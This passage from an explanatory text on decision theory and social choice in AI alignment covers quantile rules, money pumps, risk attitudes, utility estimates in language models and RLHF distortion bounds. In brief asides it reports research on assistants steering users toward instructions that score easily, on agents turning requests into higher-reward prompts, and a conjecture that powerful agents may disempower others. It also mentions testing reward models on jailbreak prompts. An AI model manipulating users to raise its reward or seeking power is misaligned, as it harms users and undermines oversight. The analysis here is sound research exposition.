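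An agent can safely discard every dominated action, but several actions often remain. If one action has a higher chance of the worst outcome than another, even by one in a million, it cannot dominate the other, however much better its other outcomes are.

### Quantiles and win rates

Some rules decide the remaining cases without using the gaps between utilities. The economist Charles Manski studied one in 1988, and Marzena Rostek gave axioms for it in 2010. It compares lotteries by the outcome at which the accumulated probability, counted from the worst outcome up, reaches a fixed share q. The lottery for which that outcome is best is chosen. With q at 50%, this is the lottery with the best median. An increasing transformation of the utilities never changes the choice.

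A median maximiser prefers a 51% chance of A, with C otherwise, to B for certain. Someone who maximises the 10% quantile is more cautious, but still prefers a 91% chance of A, with C otherwise, to B. Neither choice depends on how bad C is. Suppose A is a flight in business class, B is the same flight in economy and C is a fatal crash. The more cautious person would accept a 9% chance of death to fly in business class, but not an 11% chance.

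The rule gives up a certain B for a gamble between A and C whenever the chance of C is below q. In effect, it gives B, and every other outcome between A and C, a utility of 1 − q on a lottery scale with C at 0 and A at 1. An expected-utility maximiser who prefers an aisle seat in economy to a middle seat will demand a better chance of A to give up the aisle seat than to give up the middle seat, whereas a quantile maximiser demands the same chance for both. The rule uses q in place of the sizes of the gaps between outcomes, which the ranking lacks, but the ranking provides no basis for choosing q either.

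Another rule is to choose the lottery that more often gives the better outcome when we draw once from each. Under this rule, we would also choose the 51% chance of A over B, and our choices can form a cycle, in which every lottery loses to another. The statistician Bradley Efron devised dice that show this. The numbers on the dice only rank seven outcomes from worst to best.

| Die | Faces | Beats, two times in three |
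|---|---|---|
| Red | 4, 4, 4, 4, 0, 0 | Blue |
| Blue | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | Green |
| Green | 6, 6, 2, 2, 2, 2 | Yellow |
| Yellow | 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1 | Red |

The cycles disappear if every lottery is compared with the same fixed benchmark lottery. Each outcome then has its own chance of beating the benchmark, counting a tie as half a win, and a lottery's score is the average of those chances, weighted by how likely each outcome is. This is expected utility, with the chances of winning as the utilities, so the benchmark determines the gaps between outcomes. If the benchmark gives A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, the scores of A, B and C are 0.60, 0.15 and 0.05, and an even chance of A or C scores higher than B. If it gives C 80% of the time and A and B 10% each, the scores are 0.95, 0.85 and 0.40, and B scores higher than an even chance of A or C.

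### Reinforcement learning with ordinal rewards

*Deep Ordinal Reinforcement Learning* (Zap, Joppen and Fürnkranz, 2019) presents a learning algorithm based on win rates. In ordinary Q-learning, an agent estimates the total reward that will follow each action, giving later rewards less weight. This algorithm replaces that total with a tally of how often each rank of reward follows the action. After each step, the agent moves the action's tally towards one count for the rank it just received plus the discounted tally it expects from the next state. To choose an action, it converts each action's tally into proportions, treats them as probabilities, and picks the action with the highest average win rate against the other available actions.

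This average depends on which other actions are available. Suppose one action gives B for certain and another gives A 51% of the time and C otherwise. The gamble beats B 51% of the time, so the agent chooses it. Now add a third action that always gives an outcome slightly worse than B but better than C. B beats it every time and the gamble beats it 51% of the time, so B's average rises to 74.5% while the gamble's stays at 51%. The agent switches to B because of an option it would never take. Converting tallies into proportions also discards the number of rewards, so ten top rewards in a row count the same as a hundred.

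Zap and colleagues motivate their approach with a medical example. If rewards are numbers, enough cured patients can outweigh one death, unless the designer makes the penalty for death infinite. But win rates also allow cures to outweigh deaths, since a treatment that cures 51% of patients and kills the rest beats one that leaves everybody stable. The researchers note that a designer can add a rule to avoid the lowest rank completely, and in this example only that rule would exclude the deadly treatment.

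They tested the method on two benchmark control problems, CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and Acrobot, in which it swings up a jointed arm. They compared it with standard learning from the original rewards and from altered ones. When the methods stored values in tables, the ordinal method learned CartPole faster than the standard one. On Acrobot it started more slowly but reached a similar success rate, about 30%, after 10,000 attempts. With neural networks and 1,000 attempts, the ordinal method and standard learning from the original rewards both solved Acrobot almost every time, while standard learning from the altered rewards succeeded about 60% of the time. The ordinal method took about twice as long to run in that test.

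The altered rewards are a weak test of whether the gaps between rewards matter. Zap and colleagues subtracted the lowest reward from each reward and divided by 100, a positive linear transformation that leaves the relative gaps unchanged. However, subtracting a constant at every step changes the totals by different amounts when attempts differ in length, and dividing by 100 gives the network a smaller signal. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary algorithms are sensitive to the zero and unit of their rewards, but not what happens when a designer gets the relative sizes of the rewards wrong.

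### Why an agent might need expected utility

AI researchers took expected utility from economics. Naudé (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, quotes a description of their aim as building "a synthetic homo economicus". The main argument that capable agents will maximize expected utility is that others could exploit them if they didn't.

Efron's dice provide an example. An agent that chooses dice by win rate and holds the red die will pay a penny to swap it for the yellow one, another penny to get the green one, a third to get the blue one, and a fourth to get the red one back. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump, because the agent ends up with the die it started with and four fewer pennies.

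Quantile rules never produce such cycles, but they violate independence, which a trader can also exploit. Suppose a median maximiser holds a ticket with a 90% chance of entering a draw. The draw gives A 51% of the time and C otherwise, and a ticket that doesn't enter the draw gives C. The overall chance of A is about 46%, so the ticket's median is C. A trader offers to replace the draw with a guaranteed B for a penny. The agent accepts because this raises the median to B. If the ticket then qualifies, the agent has a guaranteed B but prefers a 51% chance of A, so it pays another penny to get the draw back. Whether or not the ticket qualifies, the agent ends up with what the original ticket would have given it, minus at least a penny. An agent that foresaw the second trade would refuse the first, but its median would stay at C because it could not trust itself to keep B.

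*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) sets out the general argument that highly capable AI will act as if it maximised expected utility. If violating any of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms makes an agent exploitable, and highly capable AI will not be exploitable, then such AI will satisfy the axioms and so act in this way.

Reinforcement learning usually also assumes that the utility of a whole sequence of events is the sum of rewards for single steps. The axioms do not imply this. If preferences between lotteries over sequences satisfy them, it follows only that each sequence has a utility. Suppose an assistant chooses on Monday whether to promise a report and on Friday whether to send one. Its user gets a utility of 1 if it does both or neither, and 0 if it breaks its promise or sends an unexpected report. The two sequences with utility 1 include each Monday action and each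 Friday action once, and so do the two with utility 0. If each utility were Monday's reward plus Friday's, both pairs would therefore have the same total, but their totals are 2 and 0.

Separate rewards work here only if the state on Friday includes a record of the promise. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) stresses this requirement, and David Abel and colleagues (2021) and Michael Bowling and colleagues (2023) have stated it formally.

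Even if the exploitation argument were sound, it would show only that a capable agent maximises the average of some utility function, not that scores fitted to comparisons are the right function. An agent can avoid every money pump while scoring three outcomes 10, 9 and 0 and maximising the average, even if the user it acts for chooses between lotteries over those outcomes as if they were worth 10, 1 and 0.

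### Does the exploitation argument hold for AI?

Bales thinks the argument fails at every step, although weaker versions survive. Philosophers have offered money pumps against violations of completeness, transitivity and independence, but not against violations of continuity. An agent violates continuity if, for example, it will not accept any risk of C, however small, to get A instead of B. It will pay a penny to remove a 10% risk of C, and the same penny to remove a risk of one in a billion. That may be unwise, but the agent gets something for its money, so it does not face a guaranteed loss. Bales suggests that someone who wants to keep the argument could either drop continuity and use a less restrictive model or keep continuity as a simplifying assumption.

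He also doubts that capable systems will avoid exploitation completely. A weakness does no harm unless somebody knows about it and can use it. Satisfying the axioms does not protect an agent from people who give it false information or have better information than it does, which is how fraudsters and investors usually succeed. Company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles even if each member's preferences are consistent, yet they survive in competitive markets. Satisfying the axioms in every possible situation also takes effort that developers could put into other improvements, and exact maximisation over a detailed description of the world is computationally intractable.

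Bales points out that any behaviour maximises the expected value of some utility function. For example, an agent might pay a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get the apple back. Its preferences seem cyclical, but we can also describe it as preferring a banana at the first trade, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third. We can use expected utility theory to predict behaviour only if we restrict what the utility function may depend on.

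Training and competition will probably push AI systems towards expected utility, most strongly in common situations and in those where people try to exploit them. This counts against using win rates in an agent that trades with strangers, but it is a weaker reason to require one consistent scale for everything an agent might ever face.

### Values that resist a common scale

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to completeness in particular. Someone may have to choose between a democratic country where they risk severe poverty and a secure life without political freedom. They may prefer neither option and still not regard the two as equally good. If the options were equally good, adding $100 to one should make it better, but the person may remain torn. Assigning each option a single utility number can't represent this, because either one number is larger or the two are equal.

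Such preferences are also open to a money pump. A person with no preference between the two lives swaps the first for the second, and then swaps the second for the first life minus $100. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply, following Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen, that an agent can avoid this loss by refusing any option that is worse than one it has already turned down. But the agent then has to remember its earlier options, and its choice between the same two options can depend on what it rejected before.

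Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that incomplete preferences could make an AI assistant safer. If an assistant maximises its total reward over a long period, and the reward depends on its current instructions, it has an incentive to steer its user towards instructions that are easy to satisfy. To avoid this, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose giving the assistant complete preferences among outcomes under the same schedule of instructions, and none between outcomes under different schedules.

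This concern is greater for rewards learned from comparisons. The arbitrary constant in each prompt's Bradley–Terry scores no longer cancels when an agent can influence which prompt comes next. If medical answers scored 10 points more than essays because of that constant, an agent that maximised total score would have an incentive to turn essay requests into medical questions. Removing the agent's preferences across schedules would remove this incentive, though Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say it is unclear how to build agents with such limited preferences at scale. Removing them also would not help a developer who has to choose between improving essays and improving medical answers.

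*Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) starts from conflicts between moral judgements, such as one the philosopher Derek Parfit described about population size. Adding people whose lives are worth living, without harming anybody, does not seem to make the world worse. Then raising average welfare and sharing it equally seems to make the world better. But repeating these two steps enough times turns a small, very happy population into a huge one whose lives are barely worth living, which seems worse. No ranking can respect all three judgements, because they form a cycle.

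Eckersley proposes that AI systems making high-stakes decisions should have uncertain objectives. One way to do this is to leave some comparisons undecided. At least two in the cycle must be undecided, because a single one would follow from the others by transitivity. Another way is to assign probabilities to different rankings. Every ranking contradicts at least one judgement in the cycle, so the probabilities of contradicting each judgement add up to at least 1. If the cycle has n judgements, at least one of them therefore has a probability of 1/n or more of being contradicted.

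Eckersley suggests that an uncertain system could take the action most likely to be best if that action leads by a sufficient margin, and ask for supervision otherwise. Like the win-rate rule, this ignores how bad each mistake would be. If a system is 70% sure that stopping a treatment is slightly better and 30% sure that it is a grave wrong, stopping is most likely to be best. But the system can't weigh the small benefit against the grave wrong, because a probability distribution over rankings doesn't include their sizes. Asking for supervision is safer in such a case, but a margin based only on probabilities won't reliably trigger the request.

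Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents that are certain of their open-ended objectives will almost always try to disempower others, and that agents with uncertain objectives will do so only when others threaten a wide range of those objectives. He offers no proof of either claim. Uncertainty may make an agent more tolerant, but money and influence are useful for most objectives, so an agent that doesn't know which objective is right may still want more of both.

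### Whose attitude to risk?

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes two people, Nate and Kate, who are planning dinner. Both value a popular new restaurant more than twice as much as a mediocre one that takes reservations, and both think they have a 50% chance of getting a table at the new one. Nate tries the new restaurant, and Kate books the mediocre one.

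Suppose Nate and Kate both rate the new restaurant 10, the mediocre one 4 and no dinner 0. An assistant that averages these ratings gets 5 for the gamble and 4 for the reservation, so it gambles on behalf of both. It could not learn the difference between Nate and Kate from more ratings or more choices between guaranteed dinners. If each picks the new restaurant 88% of the time when both restaurants have free tables, a Bradley–Terry model produces the same restaurant scores for Nate as for Kate.

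We can describe Kate's caution in two ways. We can replace her ratings with their square roots, 3.16, 2 and 0, which could be her von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. The gamble then averages 1.58, less than the reservation's 2. Or we can keep her ratings and change how she weighs probabilities, as in the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility. This theory takes the formula for average utility given above and replaces each probability of doing at least as well as a given outcome with a function of that probability. If Kate squares the probabilities, the gamble is worth 0.25 × 10 = 2.5, less than the reservation's 4.

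A pair of choices that Maurice Allais published in 1953 distinguishes the two descriptions. Most people prefer a sure $1 million to a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. With u(0) set at 0, expected utility can't fit both preferences, because the first implies that 0.11 × u($1 million) is larger than 0.10 × u($5 million) and the second implies the reverse. A rule that weights each step up in utility by the squared probability of reaching it can fit both, for example with utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for nothing, $1 million and $5 million. The sure $1 million then scores 1 and the lottery 0.99, while the 10% chance of $5 million scores 0.020 and the 11% chance of $1 million 0.012.

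Clatterbuck and colleagues conclude that expected utility requires strict risk neutrality. That is correct if utilities measure strength of preference, as the restaurant ratings do. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities include a person's caution, so they can represent Kate's preferences, but not those of somebody who makes both of Allais's choices.

People are often cautious when outcomes are uncertain. In a 2002 experiment, Charles Holt and Susan Laury offered people ten choices between a safer lottery, with prizes of $2.00 and $1.60, and a riskier one, with prizes of $3.85 and $0.10. Over the ten choices, the chance of the larger prize in both lotteries rose from 10% to 100%. Somebody who maximised average winnings would take the safer lottery four times and then switch. Depending on the stakes, 56–81% of people took the safer lottery more often than that, 13–29% were risk-neutral and 6–15%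 sought risk. Hans Binswanger offered lotteries to Indian farmers, some worth more than a month's income, and found that nearly all the farmers were somewhat cautious, and more so when the stakes were higher.

An agent that acts for a cautious user doesn't always have to be as cautious as the user. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish a proxy, which represents its user, from a tool, which a developer designs to produce good results. They think a proxy should normally defer to its user's attitude to risk. An assistant that arranges meetings in Kate's name misrepresents her if it gambles as Nate would. For a tool, this is less clear. Developers might require one attitude for everybody, or allow any attitude within reasonable limits, just as we let drivers take different amounts of risk but don't let them go 30 miles an hour over the speed limit.

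The answer depends partly on why people dislike risk. Suppose a financial adviser secretly bets a cautious client's savings and wins. If the client dislikes risk only because it might leave them with less money, they have lost nothing they value. But if they also object to risk itself, the adviser has harmed them despite the profit.

A user's caution about single decisions can also conflict with their long-term aims. Suppose an agent chooses for a user 100 times between a sure $400 and an independent even chance of $1,000. Always taking the sure amount yields $40,000. Always gambling yields $50,000 on average, and less than $40,000 only about 2% of the time. A user who would refuse any one of these gambles may well prefer the whole series, so an agent that copied their single choices would serve them badly. This argument does not apply to one-time decisions, such as whether a patient should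 have an operation that would be done only once.

Buchak argues that someone who decides for a person whose attitude to risk is unknown should adopt the most risk-averse attitude that is still reasonable. Developers who have collected only comparisons between guaranteed outcomes don't know any user's attitude to risk, so they are in this position. Averaging reward scores assumes a specific attitude to risk that no user has reported, so it is not a neutral default.

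### Do language models maximise expected utility?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for utilities in language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They asked 23 models to choose between two outcomes at a time, answering only "A" or "B". Each model judged a pair 20 times, ten times in each order, so the researchers could measure how often it chose each outcome.

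To turn frequencies into utilities, Mazeika and colleagues used a version of Thurstone's model in which each outcome has its own average utility μ and its own spread σ. The probability of choosing x over y is

Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a point. By default they sample about 9,000 of the 124,750 possible pairs, fit μ and σ to those, and test whether the fitted utilities predict choices they have held back.

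| | GPT-4o | Random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Held-back choices predicted correctly | 92.0% | 50.3% |
| Average share of the more common answer | 90.3% | 58.7% |

The random answers exceed 50% in the second row because 20 coin tosses rarely split evenly. Across models, accuracy in predicting choices correlated at 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Mazeika and colleagues also report that cycles among three outcomes fell below 1% for the largest models.

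The researchers tested expected utility as well as the ranking by asking the models to choose between outcomes and lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. They estimated a utility for each lottery and compared it with the average utility of the lottery's outcomes. The typical difference was smaller in more capable models (its correlation with MMLU scores was −0.87). They found a similar trend when they described an uncertain event, such as an election, without stating probabilities, so the models could not simply have multiplied the numbers in the question.

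Bales's objection that any behaviour maximises some utility has less force here, because Mazeika and colleagues fixed the outcomes in advance and a model could therefore have failed the test. But they inferred the utilities of outcomes from the noise in the model's choices, so the experiment jointly tests whether the model satisfies the axioms and whether the utility scale inferred from that noise matches the scale implied by its choices involving lotteries.

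Suppose the noise scale puts C at 0, B at 0.5 and A at 1, and the model is indifferent between B and a lottery that gives A with 80% probability and C otherwise. The lottery's fitted utility is 0.5, because it ties with B, but the average utility of its outcomes is 0.8, so the model fails the test by 0.3. Its preferences could still satisfy every axiom, with B at 0.8 on a utility scale derived from choices between lotteries.

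The trend with capability is also hard to interpret. If a weak model answers erratically, both utilities are estimated poorly, which would widen the difference between them even if the model's underlying preferences followed the theory. More capable models answer more consistently, so some of the improvement may come from less noise. The 23 models, all now old, also include several from the same families, such as Llama and Qwen, which makes the correlations less informative than they would be for unrelated models.

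The models had to answer "A" or "B", with no option for "undecided". Mazeika and colleagues treat more decisive answers as a sign of more complete preferences, but a forced choice can't show whether an answer reflects a preference or a habit of answering. The researchers could have tested for gaps in the preferences by adding a small improvement, such as $100, to one of two evenly matched outcomes and checking whether the choice reliably changed.

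A model's answers to hypothetical questions may also differ from what it does when it isn't given two options. Mazeika and colleagues tested this with open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, and found that larger models more often picked the option with the highest fitted utility. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, did so 36.6% of the time.

A cleaner test of expected utility would be to estimate a model's utilities from its choices between some lotteries, then use them to predict its choices between others. The utility scale inferred from noise in the model's choices would then not have to match the one inferred from lotteries. Including Allais's two choices would test whether any utilities could fit the model's choices.

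## Combining the preferences of many people

Even an assistant that knew every user's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities could not simply add them up, because each person's scale has its own unit. Suppose Ana and Ben ask an assistant to choose a holiday for them both.

| | Ana | Ben | Total | Total if Ben's numbers double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beach | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Mountains | 4 | 5 | 9 | 14 |

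Doubling Ben's numbers changes which holiday has the higher total but doesn't change any of his choices, so asking him about more lotteries would not help. To conclude that Ana's gain of 6 outweighs Ben's loss of 5, the assistant needs an interpersonal comparison of utility, which compares one person's gains and losses with another's.

### Arrow, Sen and Harsanyi

In 1951 Kenneth Arrow asked whether a group could rank its options using only its members' rankings. The options can be almost anything, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* lists policies, public projects and election candidates. Arrow wanted a procedure that works for any combination of rankings and always produces a complete, transitive ranking for the group. If everyone prefers A to B, the group should too. The group's ranking of A and B should depend only on how people rank those two, and no single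 person's preferences should always decide the result. Arrow proved that no procedure meets all these conditions when there are three or more options.

Majority voting can fail to produce a consistent group ranking because the majority's preferences can form a cycle. If one person ranks the options A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C and two prefer C to A.

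Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that using cardinal utilities instead of rankings does not avoid Arrow's theorem unless we can also compare the utilities between people. Arrow's conditions allow the group's ranking of A and B to depend only on the utilities people assign to those two options. Suppose Ana prefers A to B by 0.1 and Ben prefers B to A by 0.9. If their utilities can't be compared, we can change the unit of each person's scale separately and make both gaps 1. We then know only which option each person prefers, so Arrow's theorem still applies.

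We can choose the option with the highest total utility if we can compare gains between people, and the option that is best for the worst-off person if we can compare how well off people are. Arrow thought such comparisons were meaningless. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Sen thought that even if rankings are enough for a vote, someone who wants to know which outcome is best for society may need more. A developer who wants to know which response does users the most good may also need more than rankings.

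John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem seems to justify adding people's utilities. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, use it to justify training AI systems on a weighted sum of people's utilities. Harsanyi assumed that each person's preferences between lotteries satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, that the group's do too, and that the group is indifferent whenever every member is. The group's utility can then depend only on its members' utilities. Since a lottery's utility, for each member and for the group, is the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities, the group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities, plus a constant.

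The theorem does not determine the weights. If we double Ben's numbers and halve his weight, the group's preferences stay the same. Sen also objected in the 1970s that nothing in the theorem shows that von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities measure welfare, and John Weymark developed this objection in 1991. Suppose two people are both as cautious as Kate, the diner who booked the mediocre restaurant. Their ratings measure how much good each dinner does them, and their von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities are the square roots of those ratings.

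| | Ratings | Sum of ratings | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gets the new restaurant, the other no dinner | 10 and 0 | 10 | 3.16 |
| Both get the mediocre restaurant | 4 and 4 | 8 | 4 |

With equal weights, Harsanyi's sum selects the mediocre restaurant for both, although the other plan does more good in total. We could reply that the risk someone would run for a dinner best measures how much good it does them. This claim about welfare may be right, but Harsanyi's axioms do not imply it.

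### Pooled comparisons work like a vote

Developers who use RLHF usually pool everyone's comparisons and fit one score to each response, without deciding how to weigh one person against another. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that the resulting scores rank responses by a voting rule called Borda count. A response's Borda count is the share of comparisons it wins against randomly chosen responses.

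Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. When the Bradley–Terry loss is as low as possible, each response's actual share of wins equals the share that its score predicts:

Borda count = average of σ(own score − opponent's score),

where σ is the Bradley–Terry formula. The right-hand side rises with the response's own score, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score.

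This result assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each response any score. A real network uses the same parameters for all responses, which can cause worse errors. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model based on a fixed set of features can rank one response below another even if every annotator prefers the first.

A Borda count is an average of percentiles. To score a response, we find the share of the other responses that each person likes less, then average those shares over everyone. How much someone likes a response therefore affects its score only through how many other responses they rank below it.

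Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Training on their comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grants less. This is slightly better for most users and much worse for the students who need the money.

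Pooling does not always cause this problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, except with some unusual distributions, the scores rank responses by average utility if people's departures from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every response. The Pell Grant example does not meet this condition because opinions about Pell Grant advice differ far more than opinions about most other advice.

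Borda counts also depend on which other responses are in the data. Suppose 60% of users prefer Y to Z, 40% prefer Z to Y, and nobody makes mistakes. With only these two responses, Y has the higher Borda count. If the data also includes a paraphrase of Z that everyone likes slightly less than Z, Z has the higher count, because everyone prefers Z to the paraphrase but only 60% prefer Y to it.

| Response | Share of wins with two responses | Share of wins with the paraphrase added |
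|---|---|---|
| Y | 60% | 60% |
| Z | 40% | 70% |
| Paraphrase of Z | – | 40% × ½ = 20% |

Z now beats its paraphrase every time and beats Y 40% of the time, so its average win rate rises to 70% and it overtakes Y. Language models produce paraphrases easily, so the winner can depend on how often a model reworded an answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours, but someone has to decide what counts as close.

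Pooling can also hide a disagreement between labelling instructions. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on Anthropic's comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. They then tested how often the models scored a harmful reply above a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which try to get around a chatbot's safety training.

| Reward model | Preferred the harmful reply | Accuracy on helpfulness |
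|---|---|---|
| Trained on helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Trained on harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Trained on both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Trained on both, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious model gives each response a range of possible scores and ranks responses by the 1st percentile of that range. Responses that look good by one standard and bad by the other have wide ranges, so they rank lower. The models are now old, but the experiment shows that some information about disagreement remains after preferences are pooled. Using the 1st percentile is still a choice to give great weight to the least favourable judgement.

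### When mistakes reveal how much people care

Suppose 60% of users gain 0.1 from response Y compared with Z, and the other 40% lose 0.9. For now, assume these numbers are comparable between people. The average difference is

0.6 × 0.1 − 0.4 × 0.9 = −0.30,

so Z is better on average. If nobody makes mistakes, Y wins the vote by 60 to 40.

Now suppose each user chooses with Bradley–Terry noise, so the probability of choosing Y is σ(β × that user's gain). The larger β is, the more reliably users choose the response they prefer.

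| β | 60% who prefer Y: chance of choosing Y | 40% who prefer Z: chance of choosing Y | Y's share of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 28.9% | 43.1% |
| 5 | 62.2% | 1.1% | 37.8% |
| 20 | 88.1% | Almost 0% | 52.8% |
| 50 | 99.3% | Almost 0% | 59.6% |
| No mistakes | 100% | 0% | 60% |

At a β of 5, users with little at stake often choose Z by mistake, while those with a lot at stake almost never choose Y. Z, which has the higher average utility, therefore wins the vote. Once β exceeds about 16, even the users with little at stake choose reliably enough for Y to win, so more careful annotators can make the result worse.

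This works only because every user has the same β. Doubling someone's utilities has the same effect on their choices as doubling their β, so assuming everyone has the same β amounts to an interpersonal comparison of utility. If the 60%, who have less at stake, chose more carefully and had a β of 50 while the 40% had a β of 5, Y would win about 60% of the votes, even though everyone's utilities were unchanged.

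Even when β is known and the same for every user, vote shares do not always show which response is better on average. Halpern and colleagues explain that this problem arises even with only two responses, unless the probability of choosing a response rises linearly with the difference in utility. In the example above, at a β of 20, Y gets 52.8% of the votes although Z is better by 0.30 on average. Y would get the same share if every user preferred it by 0.006, so collecting more votes could not distinguish these two populations.

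If the relationship were a straight line, each person's gain would change the vote in proportion to its size, and we could calculate the average gain from the total vote. The logistic curve is nearly straight for small gains but flattens as gains grow, so moving from a slight preference to a moderate one changes more votes than moving from a strong preference to a very strong one.

### How much average utility a method can lose

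In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculate how bad the consequences can be. They assume every user's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that all users have the same β. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves using comparisons.

Suppose the 60% in the example value Y at 0.1 and Z at 0, and the 40% value Y at 0 and Z at 0.9. The averages are 0.06 for Y and 0.36 for Z, so a method that chooses Y has a ratio of 6 for this population. The ratio depends on where utility is zero. If we add 0.1 to every person's utilities, the ratio falls to 2.9, although nobody's preferences have changed. Distortion therefore requires a meaningful zero as well as comparable units.

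Gölz and colleagues prove that some loss is unavoidable. If each user makes one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is close to β/2 when β is large. If users choose their least favourite response over their favourite 1% of the time, β is about 4.6 and the limit is 2.34. In the worst case, even the best method then delivers only 43% of the achievable average utility.

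The proof uses an example with one good response among many worse ones. Suppose β is 5 and 19.9% of users value a special response at 1 and all others at 0. The remaining 80.1% value the special response at 0 and all others at 0.1. Every comparison is then an even split, because the few who strongly prefer the special response offset the many who slightly prefer the others. The special response has an average utility of 0.20 and each of the others has 0.08, but the votes cannot be used to identify which response is special.

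Two comparisons from each user could provide a clue, since someone who chose the special response once would be unusually likely to choose it again. With two or more comparisons per user, the limit applies only to methods that, when a response loses to every other response, give it no more often than a random choice would. RLHF and most standard voting rules meet this condition.

### Nash learning from human feedback

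Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback as an alternative to fitting one score per response. It trains a language model whose responses are preferred, on average, at least half the time to those of any other model that the KL constraint allows. Without the KL constraint, if a majority prefers one response to every other, the model always gives that response. If preferences form a cycle, it mixes several responses. For example, if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A by equal margins, it gives each a third of the time.

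Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of Nash learning never exceeds the unavoidable limit. Their argument replaces the logistic curve with two straight lines. With β at 5, a gain raises the chance of winning by at most 1.25 times its size, and a loss lowers it by at least 0.493 times its size. If N is the model's average utility and M is that of the best allowed model, it follows that

N's win rate against M − ½ ≤ 1.25·N − 0.493·M.

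Nash learning ensures that the left-hand side is at least 0, so M is at most 1.25/0.493, or 2.53, times N. This bound holds for any starting model and no matter how often users compare each pair, as long as every pair appears sometimes.

### Why RLHF has weaker guarantees

RLHF ranks responses by how often they beat others, so its winner may never have beaten the best response directly. Gölz and colleagues prove that without a KL constraint, RLHF's distortion is at least about β when β is large, roughly twice the unavoidable limit. They also prove that this distortion is at most the square of that limit. The bound is squared because the proof uses the straight-line argument twice, first to compare the winner with its typical opponent and then to compare that opponent with the best response.

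A KL constraint can make RLHF much worse. Suppose β is 5, and 97% of users value responses A, B and C at 0.2, 0 and 1, while the other 3% value them at 0, 1 and 0. Almost all comparisons involve C, which usually wins. B beats C 3.6% of the time, mostly because of the 3% who prefer it, and A beats C 3.2% of the time. B therefore gets a higher score than A, although A's average utility is 0.194 and B's is 0.03.

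If the model can give C, the mistake does no harm, because C has the highest score and is the best response. But suppose the starting model almost never gives C and the KL constraint prevents it from learning to. RLHF then selects B over A, while Nash learning selects A, which wins 71% of direct comparisons with B.

| β | Unavoidable limit | Upper limit for RLHF without a KL constraint | Ratio in examples of this kind with one |
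|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 6.4 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 25 | 500 |

In the second row, the majority values A at 0.1, and only one user in 5,000 loves B. Gölz and colleagues prove that the ratio can grow exponentially with β.

If the two responses in each comparison are not drawn independently, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit. A cycle of preferences shows how this can happen. Suppose β is 5 and three equal-sized groups each assign the values 1, 0.5 and 0 to responses A, B and C in a different order, so that B beats A, C beats B, and a paraphrase of A beats C, each with 62% of the votes. If users compare almost only these pairs, each win adds 0.48 to the score, so the paraphrase scores 1.45 more than A. Another response, worth nothing to anyone and compared only with the paraphrase, loses by 81 to 19. It therefore scores 1.42 less than the paraphrase, which is slightly more than A. A model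 that can give only A or the worthless response will then learn to give the worthless one.

Such cases require unusual data, and later work is more favourable to RLHF. In 2026 Kazusato Oko and colleagues, including Haghtalab, analysed a version that limits how large or small scores can be before training the language model. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) reports the Oko team's finding that if both responses in each comparison come independently from the starting model, distortion grows only in proportion to β. The exponential example does not meet that condition, because C appears in most comparisons but almost never in the starting model's responses.

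A method with a better worst case can still give a worse result for some populations. In the paraphrase example, Nash learning gives Y, which beats both other responses by 60 to 40, while RLHF gives Z. If the 60% who prefer Y to Z gain 0.1 from Y and the other 40% lose 0.9, Z is the better choice. Gölz and colleagues also study one prompt at a time and assume that a model can learn the best answer to each, so their bounds leave out the trade-offs between prompts that come with limited model capacity.

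### Different answers for different groups

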